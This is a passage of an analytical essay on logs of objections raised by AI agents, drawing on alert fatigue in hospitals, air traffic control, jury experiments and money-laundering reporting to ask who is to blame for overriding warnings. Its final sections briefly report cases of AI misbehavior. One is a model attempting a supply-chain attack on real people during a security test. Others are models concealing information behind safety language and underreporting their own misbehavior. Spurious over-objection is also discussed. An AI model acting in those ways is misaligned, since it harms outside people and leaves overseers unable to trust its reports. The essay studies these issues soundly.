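Hospitals have had this problem for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn that it interacts with another drug, duplicates one or exceeds the usual dose. In many hospitals doctors override most of these alerts, and in some they override more than nine in ten. But other clinicians who reviewed the patients' records have often judged a large share of the overrides appropriate. For example, a doctor may appropriately override an accurate warning that two drugs together can raise a patient's potassium, because the doctor has already ordered blood tests to monitor it.

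Overrides that reviewers judge inappropriate are better evidence of harm from false alarms, but they don't establish that alert fatigue was the cause, because a doctor might have read the alert carefully and still made a mistake.

Many hospitals have responded by switching off low-value alerts. This reduces interruptions, but it can also raise the share of alerts that doctors accept even if their behavior doesn't change. Suppose doctors accept 100 of 1,000 alerts a week, and the hospital removes 500 that everyone overrides. If doctors still accept the same 100, the acceptance rate doubles from 10% to 20%. If the removed alerts had been causing fatigue, doctors should now accept more than 100 of the remaining 500, and the additional ones should be alerts that warranted acceptance. A company that prunes its objection log could use the same check.

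### Controllers who kept responding

Air traffic controllers also get many false alarms, so they should show the cry-wolf effect if it were inevitable. Their software sounds a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at centers handling en-route traffic were nuisances.

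Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar data from around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to test whether controllers miss true alerts or respond late when false alerts are common. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course and how quickly. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, or more aircraft coming too close together. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the data came from controllers doing their real jobs.

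A conflict-alert system in West Africa was far worse. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reviewed 315 alerts from 11 months of 2023 and found that 313 were false. Most occurred because the software displayed one aircraft twice and predicted a collision between the two copies. Of the 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said they analyzed an alert before acknowledging it, and 27% said they simply suppressed the alerts because there were so many.

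If their own account is accurate, most controllers still looked at alerts that had a 0.6% chance of being true, which is remarkable. But 315 alerts in 11 months is only about one a day across the airspace, while the supervisor of the invented log would have about 70 a day. The study also can't show whether the controllers would have responded to an emergency, because only two alerts were genuine and neither led to an incident. The false alerts also did some harm, since 73% of the controllers said the alerts increased their workload.

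The controllers probably responded differently from the students in the chemical plant largely because they could check the alerts. A controller who hears an alert already has both aircraft on the screen and can see within seconds whether they are converging. The second chemical plant experiment suggests that being able to check can by itself prevent most of the cry-wolf effect. The stakes also matter, because a controller who ignores a true alert may be responsible for hundreds of deaths.

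Another, less encouraging explanation is that the false alerts did little damage because the alerts were largely redundant. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They were already watching the aircraft, so their response to a true conflict did not depend much on whether they trusted the alarm. An objection record is most valuable when it is not redundant, as when only the agent has read the engineer's notes.

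Tornado warnings are a better test in that respect, because most people can't see the danger until it is close. Most tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Some research has found more deaths and injuries in areas with more false alarms, but some surveys have found residents there no less likely to take shelter. Sheltering takes a few minutes and could save a life, so it is sensible even when the warning is probably false. Residents may also have only a vague idea of how many past warnings were wrong, because when no tornado reaches their street, they may not know whether one touched down ten miles away.

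The boiler objection had several features that seem to keep people responding. It concerned a possible poisoning, it gave a reason, and the manager could have checked it by opening last year's inspection notes. But she had to open the entry to see any of this. If her screen showed only a list of 201 items labeled "agent objection", she was in much the same position as the students with the red light.

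## When overriding a recorded objection makes a person responsible

Many of the students had a good reason to ignore their red lights, and the manager can tell the inquiry that she had a good reason to ignore the agent. Her defense is a short argument:

1. A person is to blame for overriding a warning only if she knew about it or should have known.
2. She is to blame only if a reasonable person in her position would have given the warning some weight.
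3. The more spurious objections a record contains, the less weight each of its entries deserves.
4. So if a record contains enough of them, nobody is to blame for overriding an entry in it.

If this is right, a company could escape responsibility by keeping a bad enough record. The premises are all roughly true, but they excuse her from less than the conclusion suggests.

### Whether she should have known

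The manager's name on the boiler entry proves that the software showed her the objection, but not that she read it, just as clicking "I agree" doesn't prove that someone has read a contract. If she didn't read it, investigators have to ask whether she should have.

She probably should have read the log if she had the time, since by the earlier arithmetic even one valid objection in 201 made a log narrowly worth reading. If an employer gives a supervisor only enough hours to read 600 of 2,088 entries, she isn't at fault merely because the other 1,488 go unread, though she may be at fault for how she chose the 600.

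Courts have blamed doctors for drug warnings the doctors never looked up. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, describe two Louisiana cases in which a doctor fell below the standard of care by not considering warnings in the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a drug handbook. They infer that a court would be even more likely to find against a doctor who had the same warning on screen while prescribing. The manager's position is better in one respect, because a doctor opens the handbook to look up one drug and isn't interrupted by warnings about the others.

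### Overridden drug alerts as evidence

Prescribing software interrupts doctors, often with alerts that most of them override, and logs every override. Ridgely and Greenberg call this a "Catch-22" because doctors can't attend to all the alerts, yet the system compiles evidence that they ignored them. They quote two other legal scholars, Sharona Hoffman and Andy Podgurski, who think ignored alerts may serve as "compelling proof of physician wrongdoing".

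Ridgely and Greenberg found little sign of this in the courts. Their search for drug interactions in one national database of verdicts and settlements returned 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against doctors, while a search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000. When they searched for cases about alert software, they found none that involved a drug interaction.

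Plaintiffs can use overridden alerts in malpractice disputes. *Overriding drug alerts results in patient death*, by the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a cardiology resident who overrode warnings that three other drugs interacted with the heart drug dofetilide. The patient died, and the case settled for more than $400,000. CRICO acknowledges that alert fatigue can cause such overrides but says that doctors must stay diligent. The resident also hadn't read the patient's chart, so the settlement doesn't show what the overrides alone would have cost.

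Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacist Ignores Hard Stop in Computer* describes a lawsuit over a pharmacist who dispensed an antibiotic despite a "hard stop" alert. The patient developed a blistering rash, and the patient's expert said that dispensing the drug despite the alert breached the standard of care. Pharmacy Times' *Ignore Computer Alerts at Your Peril?* (2013) covers another case, in which relatives of a dead patient sued a pharmacy chain whose staff had ignored an alert recommending that they contact the prescribers. It is easier to build a case on a recommendation like this than on a general caution, because the plaintiffs can point to a simple step that the staff didn't take.

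Doctors do have a version of the manager's defense. In most American states, malpractice law requires the care that an average doctor would give, so if nearly all doctors override a particular alert, overriding it is ordinary practice. But an expert witness would testify about that alert, not about alerts in general. If doctors usually override warnings about mild drug interactions but heed warnings about lethal ones, the overall override rate doesn't help a doctor who overrode a lethal-interaction warning.

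Drug alerts are an imperfect comparison for AI objections. In a reply titled *Addressing Liability and Clinical Decision Support*, the US health official Daniel (2012) doubted that conclusions about drug alerts extend even to other kinds of medical decision support. A drug alert typically follows a fixed rule, so two doctors who prescribe the same pair of drugs to similar patients should see the same warning, but an AI agent given the same order by two managers may not raise the same objection with both.

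### A good reason from an unreliable source

The manager's defense would be strongest if the agent had written only "I object to this instruction." She could then have judged the objection only by the agent's poor track record of one valid objection in 201. But the agent cited the engineer's notes on the two boilers. Most of the objection's weight comes from those notes, and the agent's track record doesn't make them less reliable.

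The agent's history still matters a little, because a model can misquote or invent a document. But the 200 spurious objections may be weak evidence that this agent did so. If it was right that the paint would be late and the bulbs were out, and wrong only in thinking that anyone should care, the manager could reasonably discount its judgment but had no reason to assume that it had made up the readings.

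The manager and the inquiry may also disagree about which past objections to count. One of the 201 objections in the log was valid. If only three cited a safety measurement, and one of those was valid, the rate for that group is one in three. The manager will prefer the larger group, and an investigator who knows about the tenant will prefer the smaller one. It seems fair to group objections by features the manager could have seen at a glance before the accident, such as whether they cite a gas reading, but not by whether they concern the boiler that later leaked.

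Experiments suggest that when people judge a doctor's decision, they consider both the AI's advice and whether that advice agrees with accepted practice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German doctors in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table gives the average ratings for the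 1,202 Americans in the 2026 study.

| | Doctor gave the standard dose | Doctor gave a nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| **AI had recommended that dose** | 5.45 | 5.16 |
| **AI had recommended the other dose** | 5.03 | 4.74 |

Going against the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose she gave, and departing from standard care lowered it by 0.29. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the two effects roughly canceled out, so participants rated accepting and rejecting its advice about the same. The 248 German doctors also gave their lowest rating to a colleague who rejected standard advice (5.31, against 6.03 for one who accepted it). These differences are modest and come from a single invented case.

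The boiler manager is in the worst position in the table. The agent's objection agreed with the engineer's recommendation, and she went against both.

### What jurors make of error rates

The idea that false alarms reduce the blame for ignoring a true one has support from a jury experiment published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented malpractice suits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in a patient's chest. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* lists the five versions that the researchers assigned at random:

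- The radiologist worked without AI.
- An AI system also found nothing.
- The AI also found nothing, and jurors learned that 1% of its negative results were wrong.
- The AI found the abnormality that the radiologist missed.
- The AI found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its positive results were wrong.

In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, knowing the 1% error rate reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that people who knew the error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI.

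Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as nearly perfect until they hear an error rate. That fits the version in which the AI found the bleed. It less naturally explains how jurors responded to the 1% figure, which makes the AI sound very reliable. Jurors who heard that figure may have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if such a good system missed it.

If jurors become more lenient when half of an AI's positive results are wrong, the boiler manager's lawyer should do well with a log in which 200 of 201 objections were groundless. But a 50% error rate is a weak excuse for the radiologist, because it means a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a real abnormality, and no careful doctor would dismiss an even chance of a brain bleed. Some jurors may have heard "wrong half the time" without considering what it meant for a flagged scan.

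In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same team varied how the radiologist worked with the AI. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who disagreed with an AI system that had correctly flagged a brain scan. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it, 52.9% did. The lower figure is close to the earlier experiment's result for a radiologist who had no AI, although comparing separate experiments is risky.

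A manager might get similar protection if, before seeing the agent's objection, she writes down why she wants to postpone the inspections. Bernstein acknowledges that reading everything twice takes longer.

In both experiments, people read a short case description rather than sitting through a trial and arguing with other jurors. The results are evidence of what people find blameworthy, which may differ from what is blameworthy.

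### The one warning that came true

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes this hindsight bias as a major influence on whether people think a radiologist should have seen an abnormality. It quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once jurors can see a lesion themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist should be forgiven for missing it.

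An investigator who knows about the tenant can search the log for "carbon monoxide" and find the boiler entry in seconds. The manager had 201 entries and didn't know what to search for. The investigator will also probably read the entry apart from the others, alongside the tenant's medical records, whereas the manager saw it among complaints about light bulbs.

Hindsight can also make a spurious objection look like an ignored warning. Suppose people at the invented company override all 2,088 objections in a month. If overriding the 90 valid ones leads to harm one time in ten, that makes nine accidents. Acceptable tasks sometimes go wrong through bad luck, and if one in 200 does, about ten of the 1,998 tasks with spurious objections will end in harm too. An investigator who started from the accidents would find about 19 overridden objections, more than half of them spurious. Vague objections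 are especially misleading, because "this could endanger residents" seems to fit almost any accident.

A noisy record can therefore mislead reviewers. They are inclined to excuse the manager if they start with the log and its hundreds of groundless complaints, and to condemn her if they start with the accident and the one accurate warning.

An inquiry could correct for this with a blind test. It would mix the boiler entry with 30 others from the same week, give them to several experienced managers who don't know what happened, and ask which ones they would look into. If nearly all pick the boiler entry, the objection deserved attention. If hardly any do, it would be unfair to blame her for missing it. The managers would need the same time she had. They would still be more alert than she was, because they would know that someone was checking.

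Judging people by results can also distort what they do next. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

### Blame for keeping a useless record

Even if the inquiry excuses the manager, somebody may still be responsible for the state of the log. A driver who was too drunk to see a pedestrian can't use that as an excuse, because he chose to drink. Philosophers call this tracing, since it traces the blame back to an earlier choice. Similarly, someone who knew the log was useless and could have fixed it shouldn't be able to use its condition as an excuse.

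That person could be the manager, if she was able to change the agent's settings or complain to someone who could. Otherwise it is more likely to be whoever configured the agent or ignored the complaints. Similarly, an American hospital can be liable for its own negligence, separately from its doctors', but Ridgely and Greenberg explain that the patient has to show the hospital knew or should have known about the flaw. A company whose monthly figures show managers overriding 99% of objections would struggle to deny that it knew something was wrong.

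This serves only part of the record's purpose. A director who ignored complaints about the log made no decision about the two boilers and may never have heard of them. The entry was supposed to connect a particular person to a particular risk, but a charge of running a bad log is much more general.

Some of the blame may also fall on the wrong people. The inquiry might mainly blame the agent for raising so many false alarms, but an agent can't pay compensation or lose its job. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign this kind of blame. They asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for accidental harms among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Then they told the participants that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

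At first, 36% of the participants gave the AI some of the blame. Where they had, between 27% and 73% of the new answers shifted some of it to the user or the victim, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift. In one case, criminals used AI to fake a kidnapping, cloning a voice from the victim's own videos. A tenant who was simply at home should receive less blame than that victim, but the manager, as the agent's user, might not.

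### Three uses, three standards

An objection can be reliable enough for one purpose and not for another, so a company has to decide separately whether people must read it, whether they must answer it in writing, and whether overriding it should count against them.

The standard an objection must meet is lowest when someone only has to read it. For the invented company, an objection was worth reading if it had a 0.4% chance of being valid. Consistency hardly matters, because an objection that appears in only one run out of five can still alert someone to a real problem. The stated reason only has to be clear enough to sort by, so the first line should mention carbon monoxide rather than "a concern".

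A written reply costs more. Suppose it takes $50 of a manager's time, and having to write it makes her catch one in five valid objections that she would otherwise have read and dismissed. If catching one saves $5,000, requiring replies saves an average of $1,000 per valid objection. That covers the cost only if at least 5% of objections are valid, and in the invented log only 4.3% are. If she had to answer a log with a smaller share of valid objections, she would probably paste "noted, proceed" 2,000 times, and someone might later mistake each of those replies for a considered decision.

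Consistency matters more when a manager has to reply to objections, because she can avoid replying by resending the order until the agent complies without objecting. The objection also has to state the fact it relies on, the expected harm and the recommended change, so that she has a claim to answer.

If these conditions hold, the reply can protect the person who writes it. In Relias Media's *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?*, the lawyer Kenneth Rashbaum notes that a doctor may not remember the reason for an override when a lawsuit comes months or years later. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not let people use the record as a defense if they ignored a warning without giving a written reason. That seems too strict when nobody could have answered every objection in the log.

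Whether an override should count against someone depends less on how reliable the log's objections are on average, because the inquiry can examine the specific objection. It has to decide what the person should have done with the information she had. A ministerial direction avoids this question because a rule transfers accountability to the minister. For everyone else, American negligence law has a useful rule of thumb from Judge Learned Hand: it is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

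Suppose opening the engineer's notes would have cost the manager $5 of her time, and keeping the two appointments would have cost $400. Suppose also that a poisoning would cost $1 million, and that a valid objection means a one-in-twenty chance of a poisoning. If she knew only that one in 201 of the agent's objections was valid, the expected loss from ignoring this one was about $250. That was too little to justify spending $400 on the appointments, but easily enough to justify $5 on the notes. Once she had read them, the expected loss would have been about $50,000. The agent's terrible track record excused her from following its recommendation unchecked, but not from reading the notes.

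The same reasoning gives very different answers for other objections. The table's last column is the cost of checking divided by the average saving if the objection is valid and she acts on it. All the figures are invented.

| Objection | Cost of checking | Saving if valid | Check if the chance of validity is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boilers gave high carbon monoxide readings | $5 | $50,000 | 0.01% |
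| A new lease clause may be unlawful | $300 | $6,000 | 5% |
| Late repainting will annoy tenants | $5 | $10 | 50% |

The probability at which a company expects people to investigate an objection should depend on what the objection is about. With a 50% threshold for everything, the company would excuse people for not checking the boilers when an objection was less likely than that to be valid. With a 0.01% threshold for everything, it would blame them for not investigating objections about paint. As with the threshold for reading, the low threshold for the boilers should apply only to objections that cite evidence.

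When an inquiry examines a single override, the objection's stated reasons matter most. The objection should cite evidence that existed at the time and that the person could have checked, and it should warn of the kind of harm that occurred. A well-written objection still has to meet these conditions. In *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026), three small models trained on examples of self-interested behavior used safety-related phrases such as "setting boundaries" to justify concealing information. If the evidence is sound, it doesn't matter much that the agent might not have objected on another run.

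If a performance review counts overrides without examining the entries, the log's predictive value and consistency have to be high. If 4.3% of objections are valid, a manager with 20 overrides has ignored fewer than one valid warning on average. Another manager might have made the same decisions and have only ten overrides because her copy of the agent happened to object less often.

Holding people responsible too readily also does harm. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests as a result. Managers who expect every override to count against them will give in to spurious objections as well as valid ones. The company will then pay for inspections it doesn't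 need, and its log will contain very few overrides.

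## Why the parties may prefer too many objections

Blame can also affect how many warnings people put on record. If an authority punishes people for staying silent but never for raising a false alarm, the safest course is to raise many alarms. Economists have studied this problem closely in banking. Banks must report customers they suspect of money laundering, which usually means disguising where criminal money came from. In the United States, they send these suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and investigators use them to decide whom to look into. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a launderer, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

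### How higher fines can produce worse information

Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, showed that fines of this kind can backfire. In a 2006 draft, Takáts set out the problem as a sequence of steps:

1. A transaction is either legal or money laundering, and the bank doesn't know which.
2. The bank can pay to examine it. If it does, it sees a high or low signal, which is right more often than not.
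3. The bank decides whether to report the transaction, which costs staff time.
4. The authority knows whether the bank filed a report, but not which signal it saw, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the authority proves laundering and the bank filed no report, it fines the bank.

Some invented figures show how the bank's choice depends on the fine. Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a high signal then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal has a 0.11% chance. Examining a transaction costs $9, reporting it costs $100, and the authority uncovers 10% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report.

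If the bank doesn't report a low-signal transaction, its chance of a fine is 0.11% × 10%, or about 1 in 8,900. A $100 report is worthwhile only if the fine is above about $892,000. For a high-signal transaction the chance is 1 in 120, so a much smaller fine justifies the report.

| Fine for unreported laundering | What the bank does | Chance that a reported transaction is laundering |
|---|---|---|
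| Below $22,000 | Examines and reports nothing | No reports |
| $22,000 to $892,000 | Reports only high signals | 8.3% |
| Above $892,000 | Reports everything | 1% |

In the last row, the bank reports every transaction, so a reported transaction has the same 1% chance of being laundering as it had before anyone examined it. The bank still knows which transactions looked suspicious, but the authority can't tell from the reports.

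Takáts found that prosecutions rise with the fine at first, then drop back to the level they would have reached with no reports at all. Very high fines are worse than none, because the bank pays for examinations and reports that help nobody. Takáts also found that the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The authority investigates serious crimes more thoroughly, which makes it more likely to discover what the bank left out, so a smaller fine has the same effect. In the example, if the authority uncovered 20% of unreported laundering instead of 10%, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine reached $446,000.

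The simplest remedy is therefore to lower the fines. Takáts also suggested a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record, and a fee for each report. The argument for a fee is that each extra report makes the others less informative, which doesn't hurt the bank that files it. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of reporting, and the bank wouldn't report everything until the fine reached $1.78 million. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, so that the fee discouraged needless reports without taxing the industry.

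### Whether banks really cry wolf

The American figures that Takáts collected fit the theory. FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level. In 2005 FinCEN itself worried that banks had come to see filing more reports as "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny".

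But a few years of national totals can't rule out other explanations, such as prosecutors changing their priorities after the September 2001 attacks. Prosecutions also began to fall before FinCEN imposed its first fine, though a broader measure of fines had already risen sixfold between 1996 and 2001.

Two studies of Italian banks reached different conclusions. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) covers 2009 to 2012, just after Italy had stopped relying on fixed criteria and asked banks to use their own judgment. It concludes that false reports had probably increased and missed cases had decreased. The conclusion about missed cases is inferred from a theoretical model, because nobody can count missed laundering directly.

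*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections in 2012 and 2013, with similar uninspected banks as a control group. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports, mainly when the inspection led to a reprimand or a penalty. Reports that the authority rated high-risk and low-risk rose by similar amounts. This suggests that the banks were not just raising false alarms, which should have made the extra reports mostly worthless.

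All four researchers worked at the Bank of Italy, which carried out many of the inspections, so they had some stake in finding that inspections work. The result is also compatible with Takáts's theory, which predicts trouble only when penalties are excessive. Italian penalties may not have been that high.

After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk but only 7% more that they rated low-risk, a different pattern from the authority's ratings. The banks may have found more serious cases or learned to describe ordinary ones as serious. A log that ranks objections by the AI model's stated confidence could have the same problem if the developer benefited from high ratings.

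### Reports filed and reforms proposed

American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties that year for breaches of the law that requires these reports and imposes other duties. The growth alone doesn't show that institutions are filing defensively, since fraud may have grown too.

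In Britain the number of suspicious activity reports has leveled off. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) gives 866,616 reports for the year to March 2025, and The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* puts the peak at about 901,000 in 2021–22. British firms also made 57,666 requests for a defense against money laundering charges, which a firm submits to the authorities before going ahead with a suspicious transaction. According to The Paypers, these requests contributed to a record £383 million in frozen assets. Such a request is more like an official asking for a ministerial direction than an entry in a log, because somebody has to decide what happens to a particular sum of money.

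The US Treasury now accepts much of the complaint about excessive reporting. In a speech summarized in Orrick's *Treasury’s Hurley favors a less burdensome, outcome-based compliance process* (2025), John Hurley, the under secretary responsible for financial intelligence, said that reports of little use often overwhelm law enforcement. The following month, regulators confirmed that a bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file, according to guidance from NCUA (2025), which supervises credit unions. Hurley had acknowledged complaints that this paperwork was "increasingly onerous", according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025). Requiring the paperwork has the opposite effect to Takáts's fee, because it makes not reporting more burdensome.

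In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would judge banks on whether their controls work overall. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) reports that FinCEN acknowledged no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a matching proposal from the Federal Reserve in July, which would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. But the threat of large fines remains. In August FinCEN fined a UBS company $125 million for willful violations. It is too early to know whether banks will report less, because the 4.8 million figure covers a year that ended before any of these changes.

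### The case for a large database

Many investigators start with a suspect and search the database for that person's name, rather than waiting for a report to alert them, so a report that nobody noticed when it arrived may become useful years later. According to FinCEN, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, searched the database in 94% of their cases in 2025. Only 11.7% of the investigations they opened that year began with a bank filing, but in 88.6% of them the main subject appeared in at least one filing. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* quotes their chief, Guy Ficco, calling the filings "essential puzzle pieces".

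This is a good reply to Takáts, in whose theory the authority uses reports only to choose whom to investigate. Someone searching for one name loses little if the database also contains four million irrelevant reports.

The figures don't show how much the database helps, though. They include 21.5 million automatic reports of large cash transactions, so many people with a cash business will appear in the database, and investigators may find a suspect's name without learning anything from it. In FinCEN's survey, 90% of users said the data helped them identify new leads, but FinCEN warns that a low response rate may limit the survey's value. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that law enforcement had opened only about 5.4% of the cash reports in FinCEN's portal from 2014 through 2023. An unopened report may still prove useful, but banks and their customers bear the costs of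 collecting all of them.

The investigators' argument only partly applies to objection records. An inquiry can search a log of 200,000 entries almost as quickly as a log of 201, but a longer log makes it harder to argue that the manager should have noticed a particular warning. Bank reports also contain account details that police might not otherwise see, while an objection to late repainting contains almost nothing that isn't already in the company's files.

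### What a developer gains from a warning

An AI developer might prefer a model that objects often, for much the same reason that manufacturers print too many warnings on products. Takáts noted that customers can sue over a missing warning, while a needless one has no obvious victim, so warnings multiply until people stop reading them. Similarly, each recorded objection would help a developer argue after an accident that its product gave a warning. This is an inference from other industries, not a finding about any AI company.

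The developer and its customer can reasonably disagree about how many objections are worth having. In the earlier example, the customer wanted to see any objection with at least a 0.4% chance of being valid. Suppose a needless objection costs the developer $1 in goodwill, and a valid one saves it $5,000 in legal costs. The developer then gains from any objection with more than a 0.02% chance of being valid, so it would want its model to raise many objections that the customer would rather not read, because the customer pays for the reading.

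The argument depends on a court giving the developer credit for the warning, which it might not do if the developer knew that the model had also issued thousands of spurious ones. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to make their models object less, because users see the objections and can switch to a competitor. Bank customers can't leave a bank for filing too many suspicious activity reports, because American law forbids banks to tell them about the reports.

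Developers seem to respond to this pressure. They publish their rates of needless refusal, and Anthropic has narrowed its filters. But customers complain less about needless warnings than about refusals, so competition may reduce refusals much faster than it reduces the warnings that fill a log.

### What an operator gains from noise

The operator (the company that uses the agent) might tolerate a log with many spurious objections because it provides an excuse. The boiler manager could say that nobody reads 201 objections, and her company could show an inspector the same 201 entries as proof of careful oversight. This could happen without any planning if they just put off asking someone to fix the agent's settings, which is easy when ignoring the entries has no consequences for them. Again, this is an inference about motives, and the excuse won't always work.

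If the manager cared only about avoiding blame, she would prefer an empty log, because she could then say that nobody had warned her. Her second choice would be a log full of spurious objections, and her last would be a short log in which nearly every entry was valid. Banks can't safely stay silent, because the government may fine them for it. An operator that faces no such penalty may push for fewer objections, including fewer valid ones, rather than more.

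### How an AI model differs from a bank

A bank can change its reporting policy soon after a fine, but an AI model pays neither fines nor reporting costs, and training largely determines how readily it objects. Penalties can affect it only through people, such as a developer who trains the next version differently or an operator who rewrites its instructions. Lower penalties might therefore take months to reduce spurious objections, and they would not reduce those caused by misreading a document.

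A bank can choose a threshold that suits its own customers, but the same trained model may serve a hospital, a landlord and a game studio. A developer worried about lawsuits from hospitals may make the model more cautious for everyone. The landlord would then get a log full of objections that neither it nor the developer particularly wanted.

Other differences make the problem easier to solve for AI. In Takáts's theory, the authority learns only that the bank filed a report, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. In Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026), Maisha Horton, a senior IRS investigator, says the most useful reports tell a story, while a phrase like "suspected money laundering" helps little. An AI model can include that kind of detail in every objection.

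Takáts also assumed that nobody could later reconstruct what the bank had known, which makes it hard to penalize a bank for a careless report. But a company can save the instruction and documents its agent had when it objected, so a reviewer can later judge whether the objection was warranted. Whoever is responsible for the agent might then have to answer for spurious objections as well as missed problems.

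## Making objections more reliable without silencing valid ones

An operator held accountable for a useless log could filter the entries or change the agent that writes them. Filtering is the safer place to start because the operator can keep the removed entries and review them later. If retraining stops the agent from making an objection, there is no record to review.

### Deciding what goes in

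The easiest filter to apply keeps out events that were never objections, such as classifier blocks and one-line refusals. Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Fable 5's safeguards fired on something like 5% of ordinary queries. At that rate, the hypothetical company with 100,000 tasks a month would add 5,000 blocks to its 2,088 objections, and the share of valid entries would drop from 4.3% to 1.3%. Boiler inspections should rarely trigger the safeguards, but the blocks still belong in a separate log.

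Someone might wrongly file an awkward refusal as routine. If the boiler agent had refused to move the two appointments and given the carbon monoxide as its reason, that refusal would have belonged in the objection record. A workable rule is to include any refusal for which the model gave a reason specific to the task.

A company can also require the agent to fill out a form with each objection, stating the fact the objection relies on, the document that contains that fact, and how severe and how likely the harm would be. Having to name a document makes the agent look for one, which would have prevented the objection about the elevator certificate. Software can then check that the engineer's notes exist and contain the reading the agent quoted. The form should appear only after the agent has decided to object, because asking about objections on every task would invite spurious ones.

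A model can still fill in a form with bad reasons. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. During a security test in July, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) against real people outside the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for that conclusion. Reviewers should therefore give a fluent reason little weight unless it points to evidence they can open.

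The severity a model assigns to its objection may be no more trustworthy. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models reported only about 16% of their own misbehavior that warranted a report, and never the most serious cases. A model has less obvious reason to play down someone else's bad order than its own misbehavior, so the figure is a reason to doubt severity ratings but can't be used to estimate their error.

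### Merging and capping

Many of the spurious objections in a log may come from a few causes. If 1,500 of the invented company's 1,998 spurious objections came from one misread lease clause, merging them into one entry would leave 499 spurious entries and 90 valid ones. The predictive value would rise to 15%, and the reading time would fall from 348 hours to 98. The agents would still misread the clause, but a manager could deal with the error once.

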